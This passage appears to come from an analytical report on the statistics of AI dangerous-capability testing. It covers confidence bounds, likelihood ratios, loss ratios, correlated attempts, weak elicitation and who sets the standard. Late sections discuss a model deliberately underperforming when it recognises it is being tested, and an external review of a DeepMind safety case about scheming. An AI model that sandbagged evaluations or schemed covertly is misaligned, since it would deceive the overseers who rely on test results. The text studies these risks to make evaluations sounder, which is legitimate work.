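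The conventional upper-bound rule can lead to large losses. Suppose the loss ratio is 100, and half of the models that enter testing have a rate of 5% while the rest have a rate of 2%. With 200 attempts, the rule gives an average loss of about 1.5 units per model, with 1.32 from wrongful passes and 0.19 from wrongful fails. Holding back every model without testing would give an average loss of 0.5. The best cut-off for 200 attempts allows one success and lowers the average loss to 0.48, so the test is hardly worth running. With 400 attempts and a cut-off of eight successes, the average loss falls to 0.29.

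A developer can still use confidence bounds, because it can choose a level other than 95%, as Neyman and Pearson expected users to do. It can also use the loss ratio without a prior, by choosing a cut-off for the number of successes at which it would still deploy. For each possible cut-off, it calculates the expected loss if the rate is 5% and if it is 2%, then picks the cut-off for which the larger of the two is smallest. With 200 attempts, this allows four successes at a loss ratio of 10 and two at a loss ratio of 100. The model with four successes is therefore deployable at 10 and not at 100, as it was with even prior odds. However, this method takes no account of how probable each rate is, so a developer's good grounds for thinking a model harmless don't affect the decision.

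### With and without a prior

Users of Neyman and Pearson's methods value the guarantee because it holds regardless of prior beliefs. Birnbaum (1977) describes the standard application, in which a manufacturer tests a sample of lamps to decide whether to sell the batch. Neyman (1977) imagines an authority banning confidence intervals as discredited, and a practising statistician replying that they "correspond exactly to certain needs of applied work".

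A lamp maker tests many batches, so it can use its error rate to predict how many bad lamps it will sell. An AI developer releases only a few major models a year, and wrongly passing one could do more harm than all its correct decisions did good. A guaranteed error rate is therefore less useful to the developer for predicting the harm its decisions will cause.

Bayesians reply that priors and losses are present anyway and that people should state them. They can cite a theorem of Abraham Wald's. Under fairly general conditions, if no other rule does at least as well as a given decision rule at every true rate and better at some, the given rule is the best one for some prior, or close to it. For example, a developer that adopts the 95% rule for 200 attempts has in effect chosen a product between 4.4 and 11.3, even if it has not thought about it.

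Someone using the Neyman-Pearson approach can answer that acting as if you held a prior is different from holding one, and that people with quite different priors can all rely on the same 2.6% limit on wrongful passes. This is true, and it matters most when a developer and a regulator cannot agree on the prior odds. But the Bayesians have the stronger argument about losses, because a developer that has never considered how bad a wrongful pass would be has no reason to choose 95% confidence over 99%.

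Likelihoodists have a different problem because they use neither prior probabilities nor error rates. Gandenberger (2016) argues in *Why I Am Not a Likelihoodist* that likelihoods cannot guide beliefs or actions well without prior probabilities. Gandenberger (2014) set out minimal requirements for a rule about what to accept in *Why I Am Not a Methodological Likelihoodist*, and proved that no rule based purely on likelihoods meets them.

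*Likelihoodism and Guidance for Belief* (Tokhadze, 2022) illustrates the argument with a case much like the trick deck. A machine that can draw any number of tickets from an urn of ten draws tickets 0, 4, 6 and 8. The likelihood ratio is 1,024 to 1 in favor of the hypothesis that the machine was certain to draw exactly those four, over the hypothesis that each ticket had a 50% chance of being drawn. A likelihoodist who says everyone should believe a hypothesis over its rival once the ratio passes a fixed threshold, such as 1,000, would have to believe the first hypothesis over the second. Raising the threshold does not help, because a large enough urn would produce a ratio above it.

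Tokhadze replies that the required ratio can vary from case to case. Here a likelihoodist could require a ratio above 1,024 and wait for a second draw. If the same four tickets came up again, the ratio would rise above a million. Any other selection would refute the hypothesis that those four were certain to be drawn. Tokhadze bases the required ratio on the ratio of the two hypotheses' prior probabilities. Scientists can often judge that two theories are about equally plausible, on grounds such as simplicity and predictive accuracy, even when they can't assign a probability to either one. He accepts that in some disputes they can't make this comparison either.

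This helps a developer somewhat, because the expected-loss rule for two rates needs only the prior odds. But prior odds are still a judgement about what was credible before the test, so Gandenberger's conclusion still holds for any rule that uses likelihoods alone. The philosopher Elliott Sober, whom Tokhadze quotes, would use priors when frequency data support them and otherwise "change the subject" to what the evidence shows. A scientist can do that, but a developer with a finished model must decide whether to deploy it. The developer's frequency data are also poor, because a record of earlier and weaker models is little guide to how often new ones are dangerous.

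Mayo's approach does not fill the gap either, and she does not intend it to. In the discussion under *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt*, she says she might know a claim is true and still consider a particular test of it terrible evidence.

The likelihoodists' best answer is that evidence should be reported separately because people's losses and priors differ. A developer with a loss ratio of 10 and a regulator with a loss ratio of 100 can both start from the likelihood ratio of 11.3 and reach a decision with one line of arithmetic. They could not do this if they knew only that the model passed at the 95% level, because any count from zero to four passes, and the likelihood ratio for 2% over 5% falls from 502 to 11.3 across those counts. The report should therefore include the likelihood ratio and the counts, even though the ratio alone does not determine the decision.

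### Who sets the standard

Neyman and Pearson left the investigator to decide how to balance the two errors, which is harder to accept when the investigator profits from one of them. Suppose a delay would cost a developer $100 million, and a harmful release would cost it $1 billion in damages and lost business and everyone else another $9 billion. The developer's own loss ratio is 10, but the ratio is 100 when everyone's losses are counted. Even if everything is reported accurately, four successes in 200, starting from even odds, justify deployment at a ratio of 10 but not at 100.

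*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) shows how a test with a low error rate can still approve many useless drugs if approval is profitable enough. In its example, a drug company pays $10 million for a trial that leads to approval for 5% of useless drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is useless expects to lose $5 million and does not apply. If approval is worth $1 billion, it expects to gain $40 million and applies. With 20 useless drugs for every effective one, about 56% of the approved drugs would then be useless. To deter such companies, the regulator must set the error rate no higher than the cost of the trial divided by the profit from approval.

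They apply this to simplified versions of the US drug regulator's rules, assuming the final trials cost $50 million. A company with a placebo that would be worth $10 billion if approved loses $44 million on average when approval requires two successful trials, but gains $444 million on average when one success in two trials is enough.

By the same formula, a 2.6% chance of a wrongful pass is low enough to deter a developer from testing a dangerous model only if a release is worth no more than about 38 times the cost of the test. A leading AI model is almost certainly worth far more than that. The comparison with drugs is imperfect, because a drug company can decide not to run the trial, while an AI developer has already paid for the model and has little reason not to test it. The developer may also not know how dangerous the model is. The cost of testing would therefore deter AI developers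 less than drug companies, and the regulator would have to rely more on a strict standard or on penalties for harm.

Bates and colleagues propose replacing the single verdict with a cap on profit, equal to the cost of the trial multiplied by an e-value. Since an e-value averages at most 1 when the product is bad, a company that knows its product is bad cannot expect to profit. For AI, a staged release could work similarly by raising the limit on the number of users as evidence of safety accumulates.

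A developer that controls the size of the test can also influence the result. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) model a regulator who announces a significance level and a company that then decides whether to apply and how many samples to collect. The regulator minimises a weighted sum of wrongful passes and wrongful fails, which include good products that companies never submit because testing costs too much. In this model, a company whose product is below the standard always does best with the smallest permitted sample. A hazardous-task test creates the same incentive, because a model with a true rate of 8% would pass the upper-bound rule about 0.7% of the time with 59 attempts but only about 0.03% of the time with 200. Whoever sets the error rate should therefore also set a minimum number of attempts.

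Developers currently set most of this themselves. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts AI with established risk management, where organisations usually base their limits on explicit methods for deciding how much risk is tolerable. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, and many judge only the extra risk over a baseline such as human performance, their own last model or a competitor's. The choice of baseline affects the loss ratio, because a wrongful pass adds less harm if a rival has already released an equally dangerous model. Each developer can therefore justify a lower standard by pointing to the others. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives credit for consulting the public or regulators about acceptable risk, but found no evidence of either for at least one developer.

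Regulators have gained powers but have not taken over these choices. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that developers' own criteria still largely determine what counts as safe, which evaluations count as conclusive and when testing can stop. She proposes a public taxonomy that would reveal these choices without dictating them. The EU's code of practice for compliance, which the Commission describes as voluntary, asks signatories to specify their own criteria for acceptable risk. In the United States, the California, New York and Illinois laws reviewed in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident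 reporting.

An industry body could also set the standard. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing one that would test advanced models before deployment. The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who based it on the US brokerage industry's self-regulator. Such a body could stop a single developer from choosing a convenient standard for its own model, but its members would still share an interest in a lenient one.

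Kaur thinks that no statistical reform can remove this conflict of interest and recommends independent evaluation. She also wants developers to register their decision criteria before testing, and to publish the required ratio together with the loss ratio and prior odds behind it. Publishing the loss ratio and prior odds matters because the required ratio depends on their product. If a regulator fixed the loss ratio at 100 but let the developer choose the prior odds, the developer with four successes in 200 could turn a fail into a pass by setting the prior odds of danger at 1 to 9 instead of even.

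## Related attempts, weak elicitation and other failures of the model

A developer can combine the likelihood ratio of 11.3 with prior odds and a loss ratio to make a decision, but the decision is only sound if the likelihood ratio is correct. That ratio and the upper confidence bound of 4.5% both come from the binomial model. Using them means assuming that the 200 attempts are independent, have the same probability of success, and take place under conditions that represent the danger the developer is worried about. In the running example, the most likely failures of these assumptions all make the evidence of safety look stronger than it is.

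### Ten tries at each of twenty tasks

Suppose the developer chose 20 hazardous tasks and ran 10 attempts at each. Attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this tendency as the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks. It is 0 if every task has the same success rate, and 1 if the model always succeeds at some tasks and never at the others.

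Correlated attempts carry less information than independent ones. With *m* attempts per task, the variance of the measured rate grows by a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With ten attempts per task and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. Kaur uses the same figures to show how much even modest clustering reduces the effective sample size. The 200 attempts are equivalent to about 105 independent ones, and the four successes to about two. As a rough guide, the likelihood ratio falls to 11.3 to the power 1/1.9, or 3.6, and the upper bound rises to about 6%. The ratio is below Royall's benchmark of 8 and the bound is above the danger threshold, so the model fails under both rules.

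| How the developer spends 200 attempts | Correlation | Effective attempts | Ratio, 2% against 5% | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tasks, once each | Any | 200 | 11.3 | 4.5% |
| 100 tasks, twice each | 0.1 | 182 | 9.1 | 4.7% |
| 20 tasks, ten times each | 0.1 | 105 | 3.6 | 6.0% |
| 20 tasks, ten times each | 0.3 | 54 | 1.9 | 8.7% |

In *Interpreting statistical evidence by using imperfect models*, Royall and Tsou (2003) examined how often likelihood ratios mislead when the model is wrong, and derived an adjustment that makes them reliable again in large samples. For clustered pass/fail data, this adjustment amounts to the calculation above, which raises the ratio to the power of one over the design effect.

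A correlation of 0.1 may well be too low for AI agents. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran agents 64 times on each question of GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use, and found correlations from 0.30 to 0.77. The result most like a hazardous-task test is GPT-4o's on the hardest level, where it succeeded 6.6% of the time and the correlation was 0.30. The last row of the table uses that value.

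The remedy is to test more tasks with fewer attempts at each. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that, if the variance between tasks is about five times the variance within them, four attempts at each of 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than 40 attempts at each of ten. Any number of attempts at the same task is worth at most 1/ρ independent ones, or about three if the correlation ρ between attempts is 0.3. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) examined a related setting, in which language models rated the same item ten times, and found that the ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones on its main data set.

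Qiu (2026) checked the correction against real results in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*. On a test of 100 maths problems, with ten variants of each of ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time. Qiu then estimated the correlation from a separate set of questions, where it was about 0.74, and widened the intervals by the square root of the design effect, which raised coverage to at least 93%. Resampling the test's own ten templates achieved only 85%, so a developer with few tasks should take the correlation from earlier tests if it can. The correction worked less well for the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, which matters if a user can keep trying. Coverage in that case was 76%.

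### Giving each task its own rate

The design effect corrects only the variance. Kaur calls it a heuristic to put the effective number of attempts into a binomial likelihood, and warns against computing an exact bound that way, because the exact bound needs a whole number of independent attempts. A sounder correction is the beta-binomial model. It gives each task its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution, which is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives the two parameters that produce an average rate *p* and a correlation ρ:

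α = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and β = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ

For an average of 5% and a correlation of 0.1, α is 0.45 and β is 8.55. The AI model then fails all ten attempts at a task 70% of the time, compared with 60% under the binomial model, because many tasks have success rates well below the average. Over 20 tasks, the probability of four or fewer successes is 8.1% instead of 2.6%. The upper bound is about 5.5%, somewhat lower than the rough guide's figure, and the developer can allow at most three successes. With a correlation of 0.3, an AI model at the threshold would produce four or fewer successes in 18% of tests, and the developer could allow only one success.

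The likelihood ratio now depends on where the successes fell, which the binomial model ignores.

| Where the four successes fell | No correlation | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four different tasks | 11.3 | 1.8 | 0.35 |
| All on one task | 11.3 | 19 | 4.9 |

If tasks differ a lot, successes should cluster on a few of them. Successes on four different tasks then suggest that many tasks are within the model's reach, which fits a higher average. Four successes on one task leave 19 tasks with none, which fits a lower average, although that one task may deserve its own investigation.

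The developer can't choose a column freely, because the pattern of successes is also evidence about the correlation. If the average rate is 2%, four successes on four different tasks are about 60 times as probable with no correlation as with a correlation of 0.3, while four successes on one task are nearly 2,000 times as probable with a correlation of 0.3 as with none. The entries of 0.35 and 19 should therefore get less weight than their neighbours. A developer could average over several correlations, using weights based on earlier models, and report how much the ratio changes.

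Clustering can cause the largest error when the developer sees no successes. Suppose the developer spent all 200 attempts on a single task, drawn from a population with an average success rate of 5% and a correlation of 0.1 between attempts on the same task. It would see no successes 23% of the time. Under the binomial model, the probability would be about 1 in 28,500. Spreading the attempts over 20 tasks would reduce the 23% to about 1 in 1,250.

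Multilevel models extend the idea to several layers, such as attempts within tasks and tasks within subjects. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes software that the UK's AISI has published for fitting them, with worked examples. In one example, four AI models attempted GAIA's 165 tasks, with about ten attempts per task. On most tasks an AI model either passed every time or failed every time, and a beta-binomial model predicted the data better than a binomial one.

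In another example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions correctly and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. Pooling all the answers gives about 78% with a tiny standard error, mainly because there were so many reasoning questions. The multilevel model puts the overall rate midway between the two subjects, with an interval that spans both. This better reflects the uncertainty about a third, untested subject, but it would still be a poor basis for a decision about a hazard confined to one of the two.

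Multilevel models also pull each task's estimated rate towards the average. This usually improves the estimates, but when successes are rare it can make one dangerous task look ordinary, so a developer should also publish the raw count for each task. The simplest multilevel models assume that questions in a group are equally correlated. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) suggests comparing the result with a clustered standard error, which adds up the correlations found in the data. If the two disagree, the assumption may be wrong.

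### These tasks or tasks like them

How much the correlation matters depends on which rate the developer wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two. The report, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published as NIST AI 800-3, defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the questions in the test and generalized accuracy as performance on all the similar questions the test might have included.

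In the running example, the first is the average success rate on these 20 tasks. Differences between the tasks add no uncertainty to it, because the developer tested all of them. With a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 10% smaller than the binomial formula implies, so the bound of 4.5% is slightly cautious. The second is the average success rate over all tasks of this kind, and the full design effect applies to it. A model with four successes can therefore pass when judged on the first average but fail when judged on the second.

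A developer worried about misuse usually needs the second rate, since attackers choose their own tasks. The first is enough if the 20 tasks make up the whole danger, for example as the steps of one known process. The wider interval assumes that the 20 tasks are a random sample of the dangerous ones, but testers tend to use the tasks they can write and grade safely.

Keller and colleagues estimated generalized accuracy for 22 language models on three benchmarks. They used mixed models, a type of multilevel model that gives each question its own difficulty. According to NIST's *New Report* on the work, the mixed models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simpler methods but required more assumptions. Some pairs of language models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

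Two of the findings bear on how developers design hazardous-task tests. First, two tests with the same average score can have quite different correlations between tries at the same question. A set of models averaged about 83% on both word problems about tables and questions about formal logic, but their results on the table questions were more consistent from one try to the next and varied more between questions. Second, question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. Testers who choose tasks because they are hard for people may therefore be wrong about which ones will be hard for a model.

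### What counts as one attempt

A published count is hard to use if the reader can't tell what the developer counted. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, released in 2023. Anthropic used 328 harmful prompts and found that in four cases the model's response was worse than a fixed refusal. Four in 328 gives a two-sided 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled and scored five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and its count of four refers to prompts.

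If Anthropic flagged a prompt whenever any of its five responses was harmful, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses could have been harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2%. The card reports that one prompt produced bad output in about half of its samples, which is an example of within-task correlation. A reader who treated the result as 4 harmful responses out of 1,640 would get a one-sided upper bound of 0.56% instead of 2.8%.

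Kaur thinks the rate per response, which the card omits, is more relevant because users receive responses. That is right for ordinary users, but a determined attacker can send the same prompt five times and keep the most harmful answer, so the rate per prompt may be a better measure of the risk of misuse. The card would have been useful for both cases if it had included the number of harmful responses to each flagged prompt.

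### A rate that a better tester could raise

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, through better prompts, tools or further training. When elicitation is weak, the test measures a lower success rate than a determined user could reach. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software vulnerabilities. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% on the first try.

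More attempts do not correct for weak elicitation. Suppose a skilled user could succeed 8% of the time, but the developer's setup succeeds only 2% of the time. After 1,000 attempts with 20 successes, the upper bound is 2.9%, and the likelihood ratio for 2% over 5% is about 190,000. Both results are correct for the developer's setup but badly misleading about the skilled user. Royall and Tsou's adjustment can't correct this either, because it allows for extra variation around the right average, and here the average is wrong.

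The original result leaves hardly any room for such an error. The upper bound for 4 successes in 200 is 4.5%, so if a user could raise the success rate by more than about a tenth, the bound on that user's rate would exceed 5%. If the developer thinks users might double the rate, it should test against a threshold of 2.5%. The model then fails the upper-bound rule, and no safe alternative has a likelihood ratio above about 1.1.

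Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish only what a model can do, never a limit on it. This is too strong for misuse by people, as they partly concede, because testers then only have to be better at elicitation than the attackers. Testers may have advantages that attackers lack, such as access to a version without refusals, and they can check their procedure on a reference model. Elicitation can also overstate what a model can do. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that includes the UK and the US, warns testers about overfitting, or tuning the setup so closely to the test that the result does not carry over.

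A model might also underperform deliberately if it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model with a true rate of 5% would hold back throughout the test and succeed at a rate of 2%. The probability of four successes from such a model is then 0.9 × 0.0174 + 0.1 × 0.197, or 0.035. The likelihood ratio falls from 11.3 to 5.6, and no number of attempts can raise it above 10. The rate of wrongful passes rises from 2.6% to nearly 9%, and in a large test it would be above 10%. Kaur argues more generally that if a single decision by the model governs all its answers, even combining different tests can't provide more information than that decision allows.

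### When the dispute is about what the test measures

A test can elicit a model's best performance and still use the wrong tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science distinguishes two requirements: construct validity (the test measures the ability it is supposed to measure) and external validity (the results carry over to real conditions).

In 2026 six outside reviewers assessed a Google DeepMind safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend), because scheming requires stealth and awareness of its own situation, and the model had done badly on tests of each. The reviewers spent about a day a week on the case for three months. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability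 Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case in a deployment decision or meant it only as research.

To weigh the test results, the reviewers asked Royall's question, whether the evidence was more likely if a claim were true than if it were false. They considered reporting likelihood ratios but gave no numbers in their main text, for reasons that apply to many dangerous-capability tests. They thought the probabilities they would need were "highly subjective". The pieces of evidence also overlapped, so multiplying the ratios would count some of it more than once. Finally, the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right abilities and whether the results would carry over to deployment.

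Nine of the eleven awareness tests followed the same pattern, in which the model had to realise that it could finish a task only by changing a configuration file. If each test favoured DeepMind's claim by a likelihood ratio of 2, multiplying all eleven ratios would give 2,048. Counting the nine as one test leaves three tests and a combined ratio of 8.

The reviewers used verbal grades instead. They found moderate support for the claim that the model lacked the behaviours these tests measured, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in deployment. For example, a model might understand its situation well enough but fail the configuration tests because it was bad at using tools. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found that the exercise made them examine it carefully, but that its output was not directly useful.

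A confidence bound would have avoided the first objection, because calculating one does not require anyone to say how a scheming model would perform. But it applies only to the success rate on tasks like those in the test, and someone must still judge what that rate implies about deployment. A bound also needs the same correction for overlap. The 95% figure has no bearing on whether configuration files are a good test of awareness, though a reader may easily take it as confidence in the whole safety case.

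A likelihood ratio can at least include the doubt about validity as a number that others can challenge. In the running example, suppose there is an even chance that a model dangerous in deployment would do no better on these 20 tasks than a safe one. The ratio then falls from 11.3 to 1.8 and can never exceed 2, by the same calculation as for deliberate underperformance. The even chance is a guess, and the reviewers had good reason not to publish a precise figure based on one. A developer could still show the ratio for several such guesses, next to the ratio for the narrow claim about the tasks themselves. If the evidence for the broad claim about deployment stays weak under every plausible guess, the developer should improve the tasks before running more attempts.
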